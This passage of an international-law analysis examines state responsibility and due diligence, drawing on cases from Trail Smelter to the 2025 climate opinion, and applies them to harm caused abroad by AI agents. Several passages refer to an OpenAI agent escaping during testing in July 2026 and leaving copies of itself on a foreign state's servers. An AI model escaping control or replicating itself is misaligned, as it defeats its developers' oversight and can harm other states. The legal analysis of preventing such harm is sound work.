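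Gupta considered existing law sufficient in 2024 because fully autonomous systems did not yet exist. The escape of OpenAI's agent in July 2026 makes such systems seem less remote, but people had built that agent and were testing it, so there was still human conduct to examine. Any gap in the law is more likely to concern breach than attribution. Pacholska's analysis of mistaken attacks supports this. She argues that a commander who takes every feasible precaution and makes an honest, reasonable mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians, whether the bad information came from an AI system or human sentries. Negotiators who want State A to answer for its own systems even when its officials were careful could write that into the treaty.

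### Responsibility before deployment

Boutin also argues that a state can be responsible long before a system causes harm. When state organs develop or buy military AI, that is already state conduct, so the question is whether an obligation applies at that stage. For weapons, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions clearly imposes one, because it requires the Protocol's parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. Boutin adds the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, and concludes that states must build their legal obligations into a system's design and testing.

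On this view, an army that kept developing a system it knew could not comply with the law would already be in breach. Buying the system from a company would not excuse the state, which must seek information from the supplier and test the product. Boutin concedes that some rules, such as proportionality in attack, may be impossible to express in code. She says the state must then stop development or redesign the system with enough human involvement to comply. Her argument is strongest for weapons because the obligations already exist. For a civilian agent that might copy itself, State B would need to find a comparable duty in the AI treaty or elsewhere in international law.

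### When private conduct need not be attributed

Even when the company is independent, State B does not need Article 8 if it can point to an omission by State A's own government. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025, paras. 427–428) applies this principle to the regulation of private actors.

Some participants in the climate proceedings argued that states are not responsible for private greenhouse gas emissions. The Court replied in paragraph 428 that states must regulate private actors with due diligence. When a state fails to do so, the relevant act is its own failure, and the question of attributing private conduct "does not arise". The Court also said in paragraph 427 that a failure to take appropriate action, including by granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies, may be a wrongful act attributable to the state.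 The wrongful act is the breach of the state's obligations, not the emissions themselves.

This is compatible with the effective control test. Granting a licence is always State A's own act, even though the licence does not turn the company's conduct into State A's. If State A had a duty to regulate AI companies with due diligence, State B could rely on a careless licensing decision or a failure to inspect, without having to show that State A controlled the agent.

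The reasoning is also much older than the climate opinion. In 1923 unknown attackers killed the chairman and several members of an international boundary commission on Greek territory. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to pursue and punish the criminal. Paragraph 428 does not establish the underlying duty. The Court had identified the duty to regulate emissions earlier in its opinion, so State B would have to identify a corresponding duty to regulate AI.

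A promise to ensure that nobody does X also avoids the attribution problem. It is a "specific undertaking or guarantee" of the kind the Commission mentions, and the space treaties contain a related rule on private activities. But under this promise, reasonable care in regulating the company would be no defence.

### Due diligence as a general rule

*Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) proposes making due diligence part of the general rules on responsibility, in order to develop the law on state responsibility for non-state actors. The International Law Commission considered this during its preparatory work but left due diligence out of the Articles on State Responsibility. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that the Commission created several of its secondary rules by extrapolating from primary ones, and that lawyers could do the same for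 due diligence. The general rule might then supply a standard of care where an AI treaty sets none.

The Commission set no default standard of care because the appropriate standard varies with each rule's object and purpose, and this is the main objection to a general rule. Only a primary rule can specify what a state must be careful about. A general rule could also weaken red lines. If State A had promised a guarantee in loose language, it might cite the general rule to argue that reasonable care was enough.

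The Commission returned to the subject in 2025, when it added due diligence to its programme of work and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as special rapporteur (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2025). Her first report came before the members in July 2026. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings discussed a different possibility, that the ICJ has allowed for a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. This would be a primary rule of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, so State B might be able to invoke it without an AI treaty.

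## What have courts required of states when harm crosses their borders?

The duty not to harm other states, which Ridings discussed in general terms, comes from a few disputes about specific damage. The oldest of the leading cases concerned transboundary harm in the strict sense, meaning harm that originates in one state and causes damage in another or in an area outside all states. In some later cases, the victims were another state's sailors or diplomats, or people a neighbouring government could have helped to protect. The International Court of Justice drew on most of these cases to explain the current standard of due diligence in its 2025 climate opinion.

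### Smoke from the Trail smelter

A private company smelted zinc and lead at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border. Sulphur dioxide from the plant drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged farmland and timber in Washington State. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let a three-member tribunal decide the rest. The tribunal made awards in 1938 and 1941, both published in the United Nations' arbitral reports as *Trail smelter case* (UNRIAA, 1952).

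In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage to land and timber between January 1932 and October 1937. It rejected claims for livestock and town property because the United States had not proved them, and it rejected a claim for lost business mainly because the losses were too indirect. It did not yet know enough to set permanent limits on the plant, so it ordered a trial period in which scientists tracked the gas with recorders, balloons and aircraft.

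The 1941 award limited the smelter's hourly sulphur emissions according to the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. Under one rule, the smelter had to cut its emissions in the growing season if the wind was unfavourable and a recorder six miles away showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods. It had to reduce them by four tons of sulphur an hour, or shut down completely if turbulence was bad.

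The tribunal also stated a general rule that a state may not use its territory, or allow it to be used, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct without relying on any finding that Canadian officials had supervised the company carelessly.

The award was even stricter about future damage. The tribunal expected the emissions rules to prevent any material damage, but it ordered compensation for later damage even if the smelter had followed every rule. Canada's duty therefore looks more like an obligation of result than one of conduct.

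This decision supports only limited conclusions. In the 1935 treaty, Canada had accepted international responsibility for the damage, so the tribunal did not have to decide what an unwilling state would have owed. Future payments also depended on the two governments agreeing how to handle claims. The tribunal also cited a Swiss ruling about a shooting range that endangered a neighbouring canton, in which the court thought that demanding the removal of all danger went too far.

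A state that must pay for damage despite full compliance may be liable without having acted wrongfully. The International Law Commission later left this separate duty to compensate out of its Articles on responsibility. *Trail Smelter* is therefore better authority for compensating serious, proven damage than for treating all such damage as a breach.

### Dangers the state knew about

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain sought compensation for 44 deaths, arguing that Albania had laid the mines or had connived with Yugoslavia to have them laid. In the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments for lack of proof, and no court has established who laid the mines. But the Court held that Albania must have known about them, inferring this from circumstantial evidence such as Albania's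 close watch over the channel.

Because Albania knew about the mines, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. The Court derived these obligations from considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts against other states' rights. If the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania might not have had time for a general notice. But its lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody warned the ships. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) gives the vote against Albania as 11 to 5.

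The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions and the deaths, not only for failing to warn of the mines. However, it did not require Albania to keep its waters free of mines. It said that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there. The Court also held that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel without Albania's consent three weeks after the explosions.

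Iran's failure in the Tehran hostages case was easier to prove, because the attack took place in public. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in about three hours, and no police officer, soldier or official tried to stop them. Militants attacked US consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz the next day. The International Court of Justice (1980) did not attribute the initial attacks to Iran, but examined whether Iran had taken the "appropriate steps" that the Vienna Conventions required to protect diplomats.

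The Court found that the Iranian authorities knew their obligations, knew from the embassy's calls for help that they had to act, had the means to act, and completely failed to do so. It inferred that they had the means partly because Iranian forces had quickly freed the ambassador after an earlier attack that February, and police had protected the embassy from a large crowd only three days before the militants seized it. The Court concluded that the failure was due to more than negligence or a lack of resources.

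Iran breached its obligations again by doing nothing to end the occupation of the embassy. The Court considered Iran's breaches after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation even more serious than its original failure to protect the embassy. A state's duty of care therefore continues after the event it should have prevented has begun.

### The duty to prevent genocide

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, 2007). The International Court of Justice held that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent genocide there (press release, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, 2007), although it did not find that Serbia had itself committed genocide.

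The judges called the duty to prevent genocide an obligation of conduct, because no state can promise to succeed in all circumstances. A state must "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent it as far as possible. How much this requires depends largely on how far the state can influence the people who may commit the crime, which varies with its distance from the events and its links to those people. Serbia had unusually strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs. Its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take Srebrenica, and Serbia could not show that it had done anything to avert the killings.

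Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. The Court reasoned that several states acting together might have succeeded where one would fail, so each still had to do what it could. Bosnia therefore did not have to prove that Serbian pressure would have saved the victims, but the Court later rejected its claim for compensation because it was uncertain whether that pressure would have worked.

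The judgment also dealt with the timing problem that had divided the International Law Commission in 1978. A state must act once it learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. But it breaches this duty only if genocide takes place, as in the third of the five forms in the earlier table.

The International Court of Justice based that holding on the Genocide Convention and said it was not laying down a rule for every treaty that contains a duty to prevent. Even so, its description of the effort required has been used well beyond genocide. In its climate opinion, the Court quoted the same passage to explain the duty to prevent environmental harm.

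### Assessments, notices and other required steps

The International Law Commission completed a second set of articles in 2001, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Sreenivasa Rao, its special rapporteur for the topic, had argued in 1999 for treating prevention as a duty of conduct. Like the Articles on responsibility, these articles are not a treaty, but they usefully describe what a careful state does before it approves a dangerous project.

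The prevention articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. A chemical plant near a border is a typical example. The articles do not cover economic harm from a neighbour's monetary policy, because the link between the policy and the harm is not physical. The Commission defined risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so a nuclear power station could qualify even if an accident was very unlikely.

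Under Article 3, the state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. The Commission explained that this is a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee. Several procedural obligations support it:

- The state must require prior authorisation for the activity.
- It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm.
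- If the assessment indicates a risk, it must notify the states likely to suffer the harm and wait up to six months for their response before deciding.
- It must consult those states, if any of them asks, to look for acceptable preventive measures.
- It must notify them without delay if an emergency occurs.

Neighbouring states cannot veto the project. If consultations fail, the state may still authorise it, provided that it takes its neighbours' interests into account. A government could therefore complete every step and still approve a dangerous project, although it would remain bound by the duty in Article 3.

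The ICJ applied a similar combination of duties in *Pulp Mills* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required it to inform the two countries' joint river commission of such projects so that the commission could make a preliminary assessment. Uruguay issued the initial environmental authorisations without informing the commission. It also allowed construction to begin before the period for negotiations with Argentina had ended.

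The Court held that Uruguay had breached these procedural obligations. It rejected Argentina's claim that the one mill in operation was polluting the river, because it found no conclusive evidence that the mill's discharges had harmed the river or that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence. The Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill and considered its own declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy.

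Argentina had argued that the procedural and substantive duties were so closely connected that breaching the former meant breaching the latter. The Court accepted that there was a "functional link" between them, since both serve prevention, but held that a state answers for each separately. It also recognised a requirement under general international law to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant transboundary harm. That law does not specify what the assessment must contain, so each state decides, with due regard to the project's size and likely effects.

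This gives governments a lot of freedom over the quality of an assessment, but they still have to do one. In 2015 the Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, one of which concerned a road Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River. Nicaragua complained that sediment from the works was washing into the river, which is its territory. Costa Rica had not assessed the environmental impact beforehand. It pleaded an emergency arising from its border dispute with Nicaragua and pointed to studies it had carried out later.

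The Court rejected both of Costa Rica's arguments. It was not persuaded that an emergency justified building the road without an assessment, and it held that an assessment must come before the project. Costa Rica was therefore in breach. But Nicaragua's substantive claim failed because the road contributed at most about 2 per cent of the river's sediment and Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The remedy was again a declaration.

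In the other case, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the river without properly assessing the impact. The Court rejected this because the duty to assess applies only when there is a risk of significant transboundary harm, and the dredging did not create one. Nicaragua had nonetheless violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican territory.

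Procedural obligations make a claim much easier to prove. A tribunal can check whether an assessment exists and when the state produced it, whereas pollution cases often involve conflicting expert evidence. But a procedural victory may bring the winner little practical benefit, as in *Pulp Mills*, where the mill kept operating.

### Private miners and the "responsibility to ensure"

In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered what a state owes when it sponsors a private company to mine the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company needs a state sponsor to mine there, and the Convention on the Law of the Sea gives that state a "responsibility to ensure" that the company complies with the rules. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had sponsored a mining company and worried that it could not afford to pay for an accident. The International Seabed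 Authority, which regulates this mining, then asked the chamber for an advisory opinion.

The chamber read "responsibility to ensure" as a duty of due diligence. A sponsoring state must use adequate means and do its utmost to obtain compliance, but it does not have to achieve it in every case. It needs laws, regulations and administrative measures to supervise the company, and a contract with the company is not enough. This is probably the most useful judicial guidance on the words "shall ensure", though the chamber was helped by another provision of the Convention, which exempts a state from liability for a company's violations if the state has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and measures.

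The chamber also listed direct obligations, which the state must perform itself. The state must assist the Seabed Authority, apply a precautionary approach, follow best environmental practices and make sure that victims can seek compensation. The chamber treated the duty to ensure that the company assesses its environmental impact as both a direct obligation and part of the state's due diligence. A state that supervised the company reasonably well could therefore still be in breach if it neglected a direct obligation.

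A state that has met all its obligations is not liable for damage the company causes. The company may be unable to pay in full, so the chamber suggested that the Seabed Authority might set up a trust fund to cover the rest.

The chamber held that the general rules on sponsorship apply equally to rich and poor states, although developing countries had hoped for lighter obligations. It reasoned that companies might otherwise register in "sponsoring States of convenience" with weak regulation. But it accepted that the requirements of the precautionary approach could vary with a state's capabilities.

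### The current standard of due diligence

The full law of the sea tribunal returned to due diligence in May 2024, in response to a question about climate change from a commission of small island states. It held that greenhouse gas emissions can be marine pollution, so states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. The obligation is one of conduct, but Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) notes that the tribunal also said such an obligation can be "highly demanding" and does not depend largely on the state's discretion.

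Fourteen months later, the International Court of Justice gave the most detailed account so far of due diligence in customary law. It applied the duty to prevent environmental harm to the global climate, rejecting some states' argument that the duty covered only direct damage from one country to another, as in *Trail Smelter*. The Court had already said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the duty extends to areas beyond national control.

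The duty arises only where there is a risk of significant harm. To judge the risk, a state must consider how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. An activity that looks minor in isolation may still trigger the duty if it adds to a larger danger, because the Court requires states to assess cumulative effects. The Court listed the elements below as particularly relevant to what due diligence requires.

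| Factor | What it requires of the state |
|---|---|
| Appropriate measures and enforcement | Adopt laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism that cover public and private operators, and be vigilant in making them work. |
| Scientific and technological information | Actively seek the information needed to judge the risk, and use readily available technology to reduce it. The standard can rise as knowledge improves. |
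| International rules and standards | Take account of current standards, which may come from binding or non-binding sources, including recommended technical practices. |
| Capability | Use all the means at its disposal. States with more resources and stronger institutions must do more, but limited means do not excuse undue delay or create a general exemption. |
| Precaution | Do not ignore plausible signs of risk, and do not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. |
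| Risk assessment | Assess the possible harm, including through environmental impact assessments of particularly significant projects. |
| Notification and consultation | Notify other states and consult them in good faith where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is needed to find the right preventive measures. |

In its 2025 climate opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights added several factors, including permanent monitoring of the measures' effects, transparency, and supervision of companies' own diligence.

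*Doing the Utmost* argues that the International Court of Justice could have given more weight to decisions of the climate treaties' governing bodies, because it counted them towards due diligence only if they had become customary law. This seems to be a misreading. In paragraph 287, the Court said that relevant standards may be non-binding and may appear in such decisions. Its remarks about custom come in the next paragraph and concern an additional use of the decisions. The difference matters because, on the paper's reading, a state could ignore widely accepted technical guidance until it became customary law.

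A state's capability is the factor most open to abuse. The Court accepted that a state may still have exercised due diligence if it failed to act because it could not obtain or properly use the scientific information. This is fair to a government with few experts, but it could also attract companies looking for weak supervision, as the seabed chamber feared in 2011. The Court reduced this risk by raising the standard as a country develops and by requiring every state to use the means it has.

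Verfassungsblog argues that due diligence is only a standard for judging whether states have met other obligations, not an obligation in itself. This fits the Court's reasoning better than Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposal for a general secondary rule.

### Why the climate standard is "stringent"

The International Court of Justice described the standard for preventing harm to the climate as "stringent" and called for heightened vigilance, though it did not say this of every environmental risk. Due diligence normally depends on what is reasonable for a particular state in its circumstances, but the Court thought it could also set a general standard where the nature of the risk was clear enough.

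The Court based this mainly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had established the risk beyond dispute and shown that losses would increase with every increment of warming. It added that the risk was urgent and affected all states. The law of the sea tribunal had similarly relied on the high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the oceans.

The Court said that the standard becomes more demanding as harm becomes more probable and more serious, and that it is more demanding for all states when recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable. A grave danger that scientists dispute would still call for precaution, but it would be harder to argue that the same stringent standard automatically applied, because the Court relied heavily on a scientific consensus that few other risks can match.

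A stringent obligation is still one of conduct. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, states must make best efforts to meet the emissions targets they set themselves, with measures reasonably capable of meeting them, but they do not guarantee that they will.

### When states have lost

Judges and arbitrators found breaches or held a state responsible in six of the prevention disputes described here. Five of those decisions rested on a known danger or a missed step. Albania, Iran and Serbia knew, or must have known, of a serious danger and did nothing effective about it. Uruguay and Costa Rica omitted steps that the law required before a project went ahead. *Corfu Channel* involved both a known danger and a missed step, because Albania did not warn of mines it knew were there.

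*Trail Smelter* is the exception. The tribunal held Canada responsible on the basis of serious and proven damage, after Canada had agreed by treaty to answer for it. No state in the six cases lost because of a danger it could not reasonably have discovered.

These cases offer much less guidance on mediocre regulation. Albania, Iran and Serbia made no real effort, so the judges did not have to decide how much effort would have been enough. *Pulp Mills* came closest to that question, because Uruguay had environmental rules and was monitoring the mill. Argentina failed to prove a lack of diligence in that case. The opinions of 2024 and 2025 give a claimant more grounds for argument, since they require states to enforce their rules vigilantly and use up-to-date science, as well as adopt rules. But they are advisory, and neither tribunal had to decide whether a particular government's efforts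 fell short.

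## Does due diligence already apply to AI, and what would it demand?

If State A and State B had never signed an AI treaty, State B would need another rule that obliged State A to control the company's agent. Lawyers have pointed to four: a state's duty not to let others use its territory to violate other states' rights, the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, human rights duties to protect life, and the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war. None of these rules mentions AI, but they do not exclude new technologies.

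Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, call such duties a "patchwork". They treat due diligence as a standard of conduct that many separate rules share. They think arguments about its exact legal nature distract from the more important question of how far a state must prevent, stop or redress a particular kind of harm.

### Letting others use a state's territory

The first duty comes from *Corfu Channel*. A state breaches it only if it knew, or should have known, of acts on its territory that violated other states' rights. Coco and Dias think a claimant can often prove this for AI. Researchers have documented how AI systems fail in situations outside their training, so a state that permits their use in such situations should know that harm may follow. Coco and Dias give the example of a state that lets its companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad whose faces the system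 was not trained to recognise.

The example works because the defect is specific. Knowledge that AI agents sometimes misbehave is much vaguer, and State A's control over its territory would not by itself prove that it knew more. If State A's officials had read about tests in which this agent tried to copy itself, State B could prove knowledge. If they had read only general warnings, it probably could not. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI and published by Just Security, is more cautious than Coco and Dias. It says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents, and that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, whereas an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

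State A should not be able to escape the duty by avoiding the information. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) asked the International Law Commission, of which he is a member, to examine the words "ought to have known" more closely. He pointed out that due diligence has long included looking for risks with the vigilance of a good government. A government that hosts leading AI companies and never asks for their test results could not easily plead ignorance.

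Governments have argued about the same duty for more than a decade in UN talks on cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The group returned to the norm in 2021, as *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2026) explains. A state has the required knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or has been notified of it in good faith. It should then take feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it does not have to monitor everything on its networks.

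States still disagree about whether this is also binding law. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France are among those that say it is. At the end of a five-year round of UN talks, the EU, Switzerland and Canada were disappointed that the text did not adequately reflect the discussions on due diligence, according to Digital Watch.

Even a binding version might not help State B much, because the norm concerns people who use computers to commit wrongful acts, and nobody was using the agent against State B when it escaped. State B would have a stronger case after notifying State A. If the company could shut down the copies and refused, State A would then know that someone in its territory was deliberately leaving them on State B's servers.

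### Harm that is not physical

A state can owe the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm without knowing of a particular act. Coco and Dias stress that a risk is enough to trigger the duty, and that a state must keep up with scientific developments that may reveal such a risk. In their 2021 chapter, they also write that a state breaches this duty only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. That view of breach is hard to reconcile with the ICJ's later climate opinion, in which the lack of diligence is itself the wrongful act.

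The bigger dispute is about what kind of harm the duty covers. The International Law Commission limited its 2001 prevention articles to activities with physical consequences. If the agent opened the floodgates of a dam in State B, State B would have a good argument that the duty applied. It is much harder to argue that the duty covers disinformation, stolen data or idle copies of the agent on a server.

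Coco and Dias argue that customary law is wider than the articles. They cite UN surveys of liability practice that include lost revenue, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people, as well as treaties on non-physical harm, such as a 1936 convention against radio broadcasts that incite war. They also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, then the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to limit the subject to ecological questions.

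This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anxiety about a nuclear accident still comes from a physical danger. States made a special treaty for radio, which suggests that they did not think a general rule already covered it. Quentin-Baxter's sentence also went on to reject limiting the topic to any other group of activities "involving the physical uses of territory". He was refusing to restrict the topic to certain physical activities, which does not extend it to non-physical ones.

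A general duty to prevent non-physical harm also raises practical concerns, because it might oblige State A to suppress political speech that upsets its neighbour, or to protect State B's software industry from better products. Oyarzábal warns against treating environmental law as a template for everything else, and recalls that the International Law Association ended its study of due diligence because it had no workable method for comparing different fields. But he accepts that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence may not suit cyberspace.

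### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The principle began in environmental law, but states have since written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle of international law.

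Druzin and colleagues also consider the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. This duty extends to threats that do not come from human beings. In a 2008 case against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a natural disaster. Normally the victim must show that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues think this test should be relaxed on precautionary grounds for dangers to society as a whole when scientists disagree about how likely those dangers are.

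The claim that precaution is a general principle is the weaker part of the argument. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars confine the principle to the environment, and others think it allows states to regulate but does not require them to. Druzin and colleagues cite these views fairly. They also suggest that developers should prove their products safe before selling them, although the ICJ held in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in that case.

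A government would still have to assess the risk of extinction from AI even if, as opponents of regulation argue, that risk is speculative and the benefits of AI are certain. Their objection is relevant to how much regulation is justified, but the usual formula for precaution already calls only for "cost-effective" measures.

A court could apply precaution to AI through human rights law, even if precaution is not a general principle. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution when it held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess an industrial risk properly and inform the public.

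The UN human rights office has also published a report on how states should prevent, assess and remedy AI risks to human rights throughout a system's life, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. Such reports influence courts but do not bind states.

State B faces a different difficulty because a state owes human rights duties mainly to people within its own jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state may be responsible for environmental damage to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to hold other European states responsible to young people in Portugal for the effects of their emissions. State A's own residents would therefore have a stronger claim than State B's. The right to life would not apply if the copies in State B threaten nobody's life.

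### Ensuring respect for the laws of war

Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions. Boutin applies this duty to the systems a state develops or buys. Roscini, in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, applies it to technology companies as well. On this view, a state should require developers of military AI to consider the laws of war from the design stage, write testing and monitoring into its purchase contracts, and refuse exports where it foresees unlawful use. Roscini adds that one legal review is not enough, because updates and retraining can change how a system behaves.

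States disagree about whether the duty extends to the conduct of foreign armies. In 2016 Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, said that the United States encouraged its partners to comply as a matter of policy but did not accept that the duty extended that far. This dispute does not affect Roscini's argument about companies in a state's own territory. But the argument requires a connection with armed conflict, so it would cover a targeting system but not an ordinary coding agent that escapes from a company's servers.

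### Is there a general duty of due diligence?

Many lawyers share the view, set out on Verfassungsblog, that due diligence is not an obligation in its own right, so a claimant must always find another rule for the standard to apply to. The case law largely supports this view, since even Albania's duty to warn of the mines rested on other principles. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of breaching an "obligation of vigilance" as an occupying power, it also listed provisions from seven treaty regimes. The international lawyer Sarah Heathcote distinguishes between another state's rights and its mere interests, and on her approach a government that carelessly lets its banks collapse may cause a global crisis without breaching any duty of diligence.

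Penelope Ridings, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur, is less categorical. She told European governments' legal advisers in September 2025 that state practice supports due diligence both as a separate duty, as in *Corfu Channel*, and as a standard attached to other rules. She also noted that the climate opinions had not settled the legal character of due diligence.

This disagreement matters to State B only for some kinds of harm, because the duties on territory, transboundary harm and the right to life are all primary rules. If the agent endangers lives or damages infrastructure, State B can rely on at least one of them without a general principle. It would need the general principle for harm that none of these rules covers, such as idle copies or lost business, where the authority for that principle is weakest.

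### What a careful host state would do

State A's companies develop agents that could cause serious damage abroad, and we assume that one of these duties applies to it for that reason. No court has decided what due diligence would require in that case. The table estimates the requirements from the decisions about mines, mills and seabed mining.

| Measure | What State A should probably do | What would probably fall short |
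|---|---|---|
| Law | Give a regulator authority over the most capable systems, including systems in internal use, with power to stop dangerous work and impose penalties | Rely on companies' published promises |
| Inspection | Obtain full test results and employ people who can check them | Read the summaries that companies choose to publish |
| Testing | Require tests for dangerous behaviour before an agent gets internet access, and again after major changes | Require one test shortly before public release |
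| Incident reporting | Require prompt reports of escapes and near misses, and investigate them | Wait for victims or journalists to discover them |
| Notice to other states | Warn affected states at once, with enough technical detail to find and remove the copies | Wait until the company has finished its own inquiry |

The timing of the tests is particularly important. OpenAI's agent escaped in July 2026 while the company was still testing it, so a test shortly before release would have come too late. Coco and Dias recommend assessing a system from conception onwards, including its training data, accuracy and behaviour in unforeseen circumstances. The Partnership on AI staff would add systems for detecting failures and limits on the tools an agent can use.

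Coco and Dias go further and suggest that a state should avoid machine learning, and perhaps return to older rule-based programs, if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out most leading AI systems. A government might choose such a ban, but due diligence requires only reasonable measures, and no court has demanded anything close to a ban.

Inspection is a much smaller task than monitoring all online activity, which the UN experts did not ask states to do. A state that hosts five leading developers has to supervise only those five companies.

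A state with few experts that only hosts some data centres would not have to build its own testing laboratory. It could pass a basic law, name an office to receive warnings, use other governments' test results and ask for help. Coco and Dias think every state must acquire the minimum machinery of government that its duties require, and Oyarzábal wants the International Law Commission to consider how cooperation could help states that cannot comply alone. But if the same state invites a leading developer to move there, it has chosen to host the risk and should have competent supervision in place before the company starts work.

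### Is there an equivalent of the climate science reports?

The ICJ could call its climate standard "stringent" largely because of the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI has two possible counterparts, the International AI Safety Reports and the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN panel's 40 members are to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

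Neither can show a scientific consensus on extinction if none exists, and Druzin and colleagues accept that none does. But State B needs only good evidence that agents of this type can copy themselves and that ordinary security may not stop them. Experiments can establish this more easily, and if a scientific panel reported it clearly, State A could hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

A technical standard would set out what a careful developer does about the risk. The leading candidate is AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which helps companies manage risks when they develop or use AI. The guidance is voluntary, but *The Legal Character of Due Diligence* (Samuel, 2022) explains that a non-binding standard can serve as a benchmark for interpreting an obligation without creating one. Samuel also observes that such standards tend to use general terms. A tribunal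 could therefore use the OECD's guidance to criticise a state that required no risk management, but would need something more technical to decide whether a particular test was good enough.

### Current practice in the EU, China and the United States

The EU's AI Act is the closest of the three to what the table describes. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can demand information and impose fines. The Act's preamble lists models that make copies of themselves among the risks to consider, so Druzin and colleagues are too harsh when they write that the Act does not address the risk of an AI system escaping human control. However, the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the EU market.

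China also relies on compulsory rules. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, companies whose publicly available services could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, who can inspect them. However, the measures focus on content and do not apply to systems that are not offered to the Chinese public, so they might not cover an agent that escaped from a company's internal test.

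In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

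A purely voluntary system would probably not satisfy due diligence. The seabed chamber held that even a binding contract with a mining company was no substitute for laws and supervision, and a voluntary promise is weaker than a contract. Voluntary cooperation can still give a government useful information, if the government can act when a company refuses. The events of June suggest that the US government can act, but it would have difficulty showing that it uses this power consistently. In November it was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The framework is also tied to model release, so it does little about accidents during internal testing.

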